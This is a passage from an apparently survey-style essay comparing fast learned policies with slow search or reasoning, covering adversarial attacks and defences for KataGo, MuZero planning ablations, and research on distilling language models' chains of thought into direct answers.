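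In games like this, KataGo usually puts its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe passing | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Safe passing | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
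| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, the margin of error on the last figure is about 12 points. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to neighbouring stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the information can keep circling, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in KataGo's network. Changing the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but barely altered the state of the game, sharply changed the network's evaluation.

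Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play above human level. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues also discuss work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained similar attackers against a replica of AlphaZero. Those attackers won 90% of Go games against its network alone and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

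### Why averaging does not remove the error

A search combines many of the network's estimates, which helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each estimate is wrong by the same amount b plus an independent random error of typical size σ. The average of n estimates is then wrong by b plus a random error of about σ/√n. Averaging over 10,000 positions makes the random part a hundred times smaller but leaves b unchanged. Real errors do not divide cleanly into these two parts, but almost every continuation of a cyclic game contains the same ring, so the network's misjudgement of it affects almost every estimate.

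Search avoids the error if it goes deep enough to reach the capture. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

Further training made the attacker better at beating KataGo's search. An earlier version reliably beat the network alone but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because its captures came soon enough after KataGo's decisive mistake for the search to see them coming. Later versions set longer traps. When the final attacker beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search. If a search considered ten moves at each turn, a particular sequence of eight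 would be one of 100 million. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits.

The two attacks are also harder to compare because the passing attacker trained only against KataGo without search, while the cyclic attacker trained against KataGo with increasing amounts of search. The cyclic attacker's training favored attacks that exploit mistakes search would repeat, so its success does not show that search would repeat most of the network's mistakes.

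Wang and colleagues report game results, but not how often the network and the search chose the same move. Their results still suggest that the two can agree on a losing move. If both leave the ring to be captured, the fast policy has no regret relative to its teacher, even though both lose. Training the policy output on such searches would reinforce the losing move. The value output can learn to correct the error because its target is the result of the finished game, but only if training includes games with captured rings. Such games are rare in self-play, where neither side tries to bring them about.

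### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against the new network without search, and none of 400 games against the network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker still captured rings, but in the middle of a side of the board instead of near a corner.

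In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They trained new attackers against each defended network. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train its target.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
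| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
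| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not need a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This revives one of the attacker's lost groups. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. More search reduces the success of the gift attack faster than that of the cyclic attacks.

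For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo network learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat the earlier attackers too. But the final attacker still won often, and so did a new one trained outside those rounds. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, so search could correct much of the weakness it exploited. The defended network was also weaker than the undefended one, which beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

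The third defence tested whether the fault lay in the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, as Wu's explanation of the liberty count assumes. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Using 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% when the transformer used 65,536. The attacker's relative training compute in the table is high because the transformer had received little training and because the figure includes all the earlier training of the original attacker.

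Convolution alone therefore does not explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because both sides evaluate positions identically and so are unlikely to explore the ones they misjudge. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The defended networks improved against the attacks they had trained on but did not learn a rule that covered the variants. To a human player, the variants hardly differ, and the remedy is always to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. KataGo's developer, writing as polytope in *All of polytope's Comments + Replies*, points out that the number of possible cyclic fights is combinatorially large and that an attacker's choice among them is somewhat arbitrary. Training on more examples may eventually cover enough of these fights, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took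 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring how well search makes up for a network's weaknesses by how quickly a program's wins against an attacker increase as it searches more. As a baseline, they have the program play a copy of itself whose amount of search stays fixed. Against the strongest attackers, every defended program's wins increased much more slowly than in this baseline. Testing with only one amount of search would not show the difference between these attacks and those that weaken quickly as the program searches more.

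### Switching the search on and off

The Go attacks look for the worst case. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines what search contributes in more ordinary conditions. It uses MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also combines a policy and a value estimate with tree search, but learns to predict the consequences of its actions instead of working them out from the rules.

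Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a small maze game; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; 9-by-9 Go; and three simulated control tasks, in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright, a cheetah-like robot must run and a humanoid must stand. MuZero can use search to produce the targets its policy learns from, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on and off separately. When search did not produce the targets, a one-step lookahead did. The scores are medians, on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

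| Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The fast policy had thus gained most of the benefit of search, reaching a median of 90.3% without searching in the test. Search in the test still made a large difference in 9-by-9 Go and the pendulum, so regret can be large on particular tasks even when the median is high.

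The second and fourth rows seem to contradict the Atari experiments in which students learned more when they played the training games themselves. In the second row, the fast policy plays and the search supplies the targets, much as in DAgger. Letting the search play as well raised the score from 68.5% to 90.3%. But Guo and colleagues' planner was competent from the start, whereas MuZero's policy and search begin with no knowledge of the task and improve together. Better actions during training lead them to situations with more to learn from.

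Hamrick and colleagues then took fully trained systems and changed only the search used in testing. Across the seven tasks other than Go, the usual amount of search improved performance by 7.4 points over no search. Raising that amount to 625 simulated continuations lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in MuZero's predictions build up over long continuations.

To remove those errors, the researchers replaced the learned predictions with an exact simulator of each task. The median gain over the usual system was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search access to information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

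### Does a slow system inherit the limits of the fast one?

If better predictions of what will happen add so little, the remaining errors may lie in the policy and value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by replacing MuZero's usual tree search, which mostly explores actions to which the policy assigns high probability, with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator.

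Sokoban offers five actions at each step, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. Choosing this way did substantially worse than using the policy without search. The value estimates were probably least reliable for actions the policy rarely took, a problem that also affected the robot-learning methods Cheng and colleagues studied. A slow system can therefore have the same weakness as its network and make it worse by relying on estimates that the fast policy would never have used.

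To test MuZero on new situations, the researchers trained it on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then gave it unfamiliar ones, some from the same source and some from a different one. When search used the learned predictions, it helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance fell sharply. When search used the exact simulator, it helped more, especially for systems trained on few mazes, and performance did not decline until 3,125 simulations. Even so, performance levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

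Hamrick and colleagues conclude that if the policy and value estimates do not carry over to new situations, search will not carry over well either, and that if they do, search may be unnecessary. The passing attack on KataGo is a counterexample to the first claim. Both of the network's outputs were wrong in positions unlike those from self-play, yet 32 visits were enough to find the right move, because the game was two passes from its end and the search could play to the end and get the exact score. In the cyclic attack, the capture would also correct the estimates, but it is too many moves ahead for most of the search to reach.

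## Language models that answer at once instead of thinking first

In a language model, unlike in a Go program, the same network can be both the slow teacher and the fast student. It can write a chain of thought before its answer, or it can answer at once. A student that copies its own slow mode starts with exactly its teacher's weights. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, a student that started close enough to its teacher's weights matched it almost perfectly on the training images. A language model doesn't get the same benefit, because the teacher's answer also depends on reasoning text that the student never writes.

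### Training on the answers alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested a simple way of training a language model to skip its reasoning. Their terms come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question by a slow method, usually several times.
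2. A filter checks whether the answers are consistent. If so, it keeps the majority answer, and otherwise it drops the question.
3. The procedure discards the intermediate text.
4. The model trains to give the kept answers directly from the questions.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer. The model was Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta released in 2023, and the slow method depended on the task:

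- Last letters: the model joins the last letters of two words, so "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". The slow method first rephrases the question, then answers the new version.
- Coin flips: the model works out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. The slow method again rephrases first.
- Biased questions: the model answers trivia questions to which a user has added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Roald Dahl". The slow method rewrites the question without the suggestion, then answers it.
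- Judging: the model picks the better of two chatbot replies. The slow method lists criteria, scores the replies on each one and combines the scores.
- Grade-school mathematics: the slow method is an ordinary chain of thought.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or for judging, how often the model's choice matched that of human judges.

| Task | Fast, before training | Slow | Fast, after distillation |
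|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Biased questions | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging, same source as training | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Judging, different source | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the last-letters task, the student and a single run of the slow method can agree on at most 46.5% of the questions (both right on 44.5% and both wrong on 2.0%). The student learned from the most common answer in eight runs. That answer can be right even when most of the runs are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

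The distilled model wrote about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each last-letter question and 50 for each coin question. A bare answer needs only a few, so the model may still have done some of the reasoning in its replies. When judging, it wrote 4 tokens, while the slow method wrote about 2,100.

### What the consistency filter removes

The filter removes errors that vary from run to run. Without it, the distilled model's score fell from 98.0% to 87.5% on last letters and from 81.3% to 78.6% on biased questions. If the slow method makes the same error every time, the error passes the filter and the distilled model learns it. Similarly, averaging over many positions did not correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

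The filter also tends to remove hard questions from the student's training data, because a model's answers to them are more likely to contradict each other. Hard questions still come up in use, so the filter can create a distribution shift even when all the questions come from one source.

For judging, Yu and colleagues presented each pair of replies in both orders and dropped the pair if the slow method changed its verdict. The slow method changed its verdict on 30.4% of test pairs from the same source, and the student on only 12.2%. So on at least 18.2% of the pairs, the student gave the same verdict in both orders while the slow method did not, which means they disagreed in at least one order.

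Training the model on the most common of its own fast answers raised its last-letter score from 30.0% to 69.5%, so some of the improvement did not come from the slow method. The same training did not help with coin flips.

### How new were the test questions?

Most of the tests used questions very similar to those in training. The last-letter questions came from a list of 1,200 words, which is just enough for 600 two-word questions without repeating a word. So the test words were probably new to the student, but none of the questions had three words.

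The coin-flip questions also came from a single collection, though the researchers varied the wording of the prompt. Adding "Flip means reverse" raised the original model's score from 56.1% to 66.8%, and adding a second sentence about the answer's format lowered it to 52.9%. The distilled model scored between 74.5% and 78.9% with all three prompts, so the wording affected it less.

Judging was the only task with test questions from a different source than the training data. The student trained on replies to volunteers' queries, and the second test used MT-bench, a standard set of questions in eight areas, including writing, coding and mathematics. The student still agreed with human judges more often than its teacher did. This is good evidence that it learned something general about judging replies, but it doesn't show how often student and teacher chose the same reply.

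In mathematics, the student scored only 7.1% on new questions from the same source as its training questions. The filter had kept 7,461 of about 7,500 training questions, and 56.8% of the kept answers were correct. A student that matched this accuracy on new questions would have scored about 57%, so errors in the training answers cannot explain the low score. A more likely reason is that each calculation in such a problem depends on the one before, and a model that answers at once must do them all within a fixed number of layers. Removing the written steps gradually during training works better, though Yu and colleagues note that it still does not match a full chain of thought.

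### Familiar graphs and harder graphs

*Masked Distillation*, by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, examined how such training affects performance on out-of-distribution problems. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter model that thinks before answering into a 0.5-billion-parameter student, and varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the student received in training. A longer follow-up, *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), used Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without thinking, as both teacher and student.

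One of their tasks was graph colouring. The model receives 10 points and the links between them, and must colour each point so that no two linked points match. The training set contained 10,000 graphs with 18 links, which needed three or four colours, and the researchers kept only those that the teacher coloured correctly. The harder test graphs had 30 links and needed six colours. Some had evenly spread links, while others had a few points with many links.

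The researchers trained students in several ways, including:

- Answer-only fine-tuning: the student learned to reproduce the teacher's final answer from the question, as in Yu and colleagues' method.
- Answer-only, on-policy: the student wrote its own response and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each next token. The teacher had the full reasoning in front of it and the student did not, an arrangement that resembles self-distillation with hidden hints.
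- Partial, on-policy: the teacher had only the first 70% of the reasoning in front of it, so the student learned to skip that part and write the rest.

The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems that Yu and colleagues used. These student models had trained only on graphs.

| Model | Familiar graphs | Harder, even links | Harder, uneven links | GSM8K |
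|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, thinking | 91.9% | 45.4% | 62.1% | 94.2% |
| Not thinking, before training | 29.2% | 13.7% | 18.4% | 86.1% |
| Answer-only fine-tuning | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Answer-only, on-policy | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 87.0% |
| Partial, on-policy | 97.5% | 79.5% | 88.3% | 87.7% |

After answer-only fine-tuning, the student was nearly as accurate as its teacher on familiar graphs and wrote 68 tokens instead of about 6,200. On the harder graphs with even links, it did slightly worse than it had before training. It had apparently learned a shortcut that finds colourings for graphs like those in the training set but fails on denser ones. On GSM8K, it kept writing until it reached the token limit and solved none of the problems.

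The on-policy answer-only student kept its ability in mathematics but failed even on familiar graphs. Kalwar and colleagues suggest that a model cannot fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring. Yet answer-only fine-tuning reached 88.7% on familiar graphs, so a network of this size can colour them without writing out any steps. The fine-tuned student also had much more training, with about 480,000 worked examples compared with 26,000 responses for the on-policy student.

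The partial student still wrote about 3,300 tokens for a familiar graph, so it is a shortened slow system rather than a fast policy. On the harder graphs with even links, it was right 34 points more often than its teacher, so it succeeded where the teacher failed on at least 34% of them. A student fine-tuned on the last 30% of the reasoning scored 52.7% and 72.1% on the two harder sets, compared with 79.5% and 88.3% for the on-policy student. As in the Atari games, a student did better in new situations after training on its own outputs.

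The researchers also trained student models on GSM8K and tested them on two harder sets of problems, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, thinking | 94.2% | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Not thinking, before training | 86.1% | 75.2% | 18.9% |
| Answer-only, on-policy | 91.4% | 74.1% | 17.8% |

The student gained more than half of its teacher's 8-point advantage on GSM8K but none of the 42-point advantage on AIME. On MATH-500, thinking made so little difference that the student had almost nothing to learn.

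The 91.4% on GSM8K does not contradict Yu and colleagues' 7.1%. Kalwar and colleagues used a newer model and removed only the separate thinking section. Their student still wrote about 300 tokens per answer, enough for a short worked solution, while Yu and colleagues' student wrote 18 tokens.

### Skipping the thinking without further training

A reasoning model, one trained to write long chains of thought, can skip them without further training. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave three such models mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. They filled in the thinking section in advance with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the models went straight to their solutions. The models did about as well on easy problems as ordinary models built on the same or similar base networks, and up to 7 points better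 on hard ones. They did best at every level when they thought normally.

Jiang and colleagues call this implicit self-distillation and argue that ordinary models cannot do it. They gave ordinary models the opening of a reasoning model's solution and lengthened it until the ordinary model could finish the problem. The median amount needed was 33% of the solution for the easier problems and 61% for the harder ones.

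This is weaker evidence of an internal form of reasoning than the name suggests. The models' weights did not change, so this was not distillation in the usual sense. The reasoning models still wrote out solutions, and their earlier training may simply have taught them to write better ones. The two kinds of model were also tested differently, because nobody measured how much of a solution a reasoning model would need when it could not think.

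The short solutions were not especially useful for training other models. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on them averaged 23.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 26.7% for one trained on an ordinary model's solutions and 20.1% for one trained on the full reasoning. Jiang and colleagues got better results by teaching the short solutions first and then a trimmed version of the reasoning.

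### Teaching a language model from a game search

The slow system can also be a tree search whose results a program turns into text. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search programs similar to MuZero on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, they recorded the move the search chose, the main alternative, a likely reply and the positions that followed. They then trained language models on these records and tested the models on 15 games not used in training.

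They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the records with on-policy distillation, in which a copy of the model was shown the record and guided the student's own responses. As a control, they ran on-policy distillation with moves from a simple rule-based player instead of a search. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column is its average score on six mathematics tests.

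| Training | Wins in new games | Legal moves | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 65% | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuning, search | 20% | 35% | 30.3% |
| On-policy, rule-based player | 35% | 70% | 33.9% |
| On-policy, search | 45% | 75% | 36.6% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the search. The rule-based player accounted for 20 of the 30 points gained in games and 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics. All the win rates in the table are multiples of 5%, as they would be in a sample of 20 games. If the sample was that small, chance could easily explain the difference between 35% and 45%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search and the rule-based player produced the same win rate.

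Molfetta and colleagues also checked whether the student's moves matched those that a search would choose in the same position. The student won more often when its moves matched. But good moves tend both to win games and to match a search, so this correlation would probably appear in any competent player. They compared the student with three commercial models, not with the same model before training, so the result does not show that training increased agreement with the search. The student also writes out its reasoning before it moves, so it is a slow system that learned from another slow system.

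### Thinking and instant modes in the same model

Many language models let users turn thinking on or off. Comparing the two modes shows how often a model's instant answer matches the one it gives after thinking, using the same weights. This tests distillation only if the developer trained the instant answers to match those given after thinking, and a developer may instead train the two modes on separate examples.

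Turning thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines what models write before their final answers under various thinking controls. Of 600 sampled responses that human annotators reviewed, 402 contained some text before the final answer.

A model can have similar average accuracy with and without thinking even when the two modes disagree on many prompts. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested how well models follow explicit instructions and counted the prompts on which a model passed in one mode and failed in the other. Thinking lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it turned 4.8% of prompts from failures into passes and 5.4% from passes into failures, so the result changed on 10.2% of prompts. For the smallest Qwen3 model tested, the result changed on 20.1%. Hunyuan-7B had the same accuracy in both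 modes, yet at least 18.9% of its results changed.

A similar effect could explain other small differences in average accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Thinking took 3 to 21 times as long and changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, but we can't tell from that how many predictions changed.

### Moral verdicts

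In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The models answered both with and without thinking. Agreement among them, corrected for chance, was almost the same in both modes, at 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. These figures compare the models with one another, not each model's answers in the two modes. If thinking reversed all five models' verdicts on the same scenarios, they could still agree with one another as often as before.

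Madur also compared each model's verdicts in the two modes, taking the majority of three responses in each.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

Claude hardly used its thinking mode, and Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little thinking, so the two models' 1% rates may understate the effect of thinking at length. Some of the changes could also be random. When Madur repeated a question without changing the mode, the three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

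Thinking changed verdicts mostly in scenarios where the models had disagreed. Without thinking, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, and with thinking, a single model changed its verdict on four of these. The other 21 or so of the roughly 25 changed verdicts were among the 105 verdicts on the remaining 21 scenarios. Verdicts therefore changed about 20% of the time where the models had disagreed and 1% of the time where they had agreed. Many of the scenarios they agreed on are textbook examples whose usual answers the models may have memorised.

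Instant verdicts also depended more on details that arguably should not matter. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in facts such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, it varied in two without thinking and in one with thinking. These counts are small, but they suggest that a fast policy can be more sensitive than the slow system to some input features.

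### Trick questions and clinical images

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 questions that are easy for people but invite a wrong answer. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

The effect varied far more between the 20 categories of question. Thinking raised Claude's score by 33 points on questions about social intentions but lowered it by 20 on questions that depend on the precise scope of a phrase. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 27 points on questions about everyday physics. Each category has only five questions, so a few changed answers can produce differences this large. *SyntaxBench* (2026) also found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on four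 text-manipulation tasks where its scores were nearly perfect.

*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two models interpret X-rays and other scans with and without thinking. Thinking improved results only marginally on most tasks, and it made answers less repeatable. The researchers asked each yes-or-no question three times. With thinking, the share of questions that got the same answer every time fell by 8.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.84% for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL.

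When a model's thinking mode gives different answers to the same question on different runs, no instant mode can match it every time. Suppose the thinking mode answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. An instant mode that always answers "yes" will match it in 80% of comparisons, while one that copies its probabilities perfectly will match it in only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Evaluations therefore need to compare disagreement between the modes with disagreement between two runs of the same mode.

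The two modes can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and Qwen3-32B judge the credibility of sources with thinking on and off. Sources that cited impossible statistics received almost the same scores as those that cited valid ones, and thinking did not help any of the four models tell them apart.

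## Small transformers that absorb their own reasoning steps

When Yu and colleagues deleted the whole chain of thought before training, their student model failed at mathematics. Another method deletes the chain a little at a time. Most of the evidence on this method comes from small transformers and artificial tasks such as long multiplication, where researchers can generate unlimited problems, know every correct intermediate step, and change the test inputs in one precise way.

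### Deleting the steps one token at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) starts with a model that writes out its working. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first writes the partial products, 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes every number backwards, which makes the digits easier to predict, so its chain of thought is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4". Training then removes the working one token at a time, starting with the first. Once all six are gone, the model must give the answer straight after the question.

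If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the working, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens deleted so far, the loss is

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

For 7-digit numbers, s rose by 8 with each pass through the training data. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser, which otherwise relies on running statistics from the previous stage. They also deleted a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, to give the model some practice at the next stage. Accuracy fell when they dropped either adjustment, deleted tokens twice as fast, or deleted from the right-hand end.

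The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, on multiplication.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working deleted gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of 9-digit numbers and the student trained on 808,000 of them, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Since the slow mode is almost always right, the student's accuracy is roughly its rate of agreement with the slow mode. The student answers 11 times as fast because it no longer writes 246 tokens of working. With 11-digit numbers, it could not absorb all the steps, but a version that had absorbed some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as the slow mode.

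Agreement was much lower on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems:

| Model | Working written out | Answers only | Working deleted gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 68% | 38% | 51% |

For Mistral, one version must be right and the other wrong on at least 17% of problems. The working in these problems is typically only about 20 tokens long, so its length does not explain the disagreement. Word problems vary in which calculations they need, whereas long multiplication always follows the same procedure.

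Every multiplication test used numbers of the same length as in training, drawn from the same source. The 99% figure therefore shows agreement only on new problems like those in training.

### Counting without writing anything down

Tsilivis and colleagues tested both kinds of input on a simpler task involving semiautomata. A semiautomaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. Most of their experiments used counters, which add the input to the state and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number n, the modulus.

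Suppose n is 7, the counter starts at 0 and the inputs are 3, 6, 5, 2 and 4. The states are then 3, 2 (the remainder of 9), 0, 2 and 6. A model with a full chain of thought writes all five states, and a model that has internalised the chain writes only the final 6. The researchers compared three curricula, or schedules for deleting states. In this example, the model would train on these outputs:

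| Curriculum | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 2 0 2 6 | 2 0 2 6 | 0 2 6 | 6 |
| Right | 3 2 0 2 6 | 3 2 0 6 | 3 2 6 | 6 |
| Inductive | 3 2 0 2 6 | 2 2 | 0 | 6 |

The inductive curriculum makes longer and longer leaps between states, and some of its stages leave out the final state.

In the main experiment, four-layer transformers handled sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs. The researchers trained 30 models per task from different random seeds and counted a run as successful if its final accuracy exceeded 95%. Models trained only on final states failed, while models that wrote every state succeeded and lost little or no accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. With the left curriculum, a run usually ended with either high accuracy on familiar inputs or accuracy no better than guessing. In a comparison on counters with moduli 3, 5 and 7, the left curriculum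 succeeded about a third of the time and the right curriculum never did.

Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the right curriculum fails because the position of the hard calculation keeps changing. With the left curriculum, the model always computes several steps at once at the first output position, then one step at each later position. With the right curriculum, the multi-step calculation comes one position earlier at each stage, so the model has to relearn where to do it.

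### Width, depth and prime numbers

A network with 25 layers could carry out one addition per layer. If models absorbed their reasoning this way, extra layers should help. The researchers tested this on the modulus-7 counter with 25 inputs, keeping the number of parameters roughly fixed. At about 20 million parameters, they compared networks with 4 layers and a width of up to 4,096 to networks with 25 layers and a width of up to 512. The wide networks absorbed the reasoning steps more reliably, and the 25-layer ones did poorly. Even single-layer networks sometimes succeeded. The deep networks were also much narrower, so the comparison does not show whether depth itself hurt.

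A counter does not need to process its inputs in order. In the example above, the inputs add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 6. A transformer's attention can combine all the inputs at once, and the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) can then find the remainder. This is harder than computing a single step, because with 25 inputs and modulus 7, the total can be anything from 0 to 150. The remainder drops from 6 to 0 at 21 points in that range, and a wider MLP can represent more of those drops.

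How hard a counter was to internalise also depended on its modulus. Among moduli from 3 to 17, the primes were the hardest. Moduli 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16, even when the researchers widened the MLP from 256 to 2,048 units.

Their explanation uses the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a counter with modulus 15 be split into one with modulus 3 and one with modulus 5. To add 11 and 9, the two small counters store 11 as the remainders 2 and 1, and 9 as 0 and 4. Each counter adds its remainders, wrapping around at its modulus, which gives 2 and 0. The only number from 0 to 14 with those remainders is 5, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 15. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can run a counter with an MLP width proportional to the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for a modulus of 15, but a prime modulus such as 13 cannot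 be split, so its sum is 13.

The theorem gives a size that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the link to training difficulty is a conjecture. Modulus 16 does not fit this conjecture well. Because 16 is a power of a single prime, its sum is 16, which is larger than the sum for 11 or 13, yet it was easier to internalise than either.

### Familiar steps and unfamiliar totals

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the models out of distribution by making large inputs more common while keeping the rule the same, which is a covariate shift. Models that had internalised their reasoning were far less likely to pass than models that wrote every state. In runs with 25 inputs and modulus 3 or 4, out-of-distribution accuracy fell further as training deleted more states from the chain. Extra layers helped on this test for modulus 2, but not for 3 or 5.

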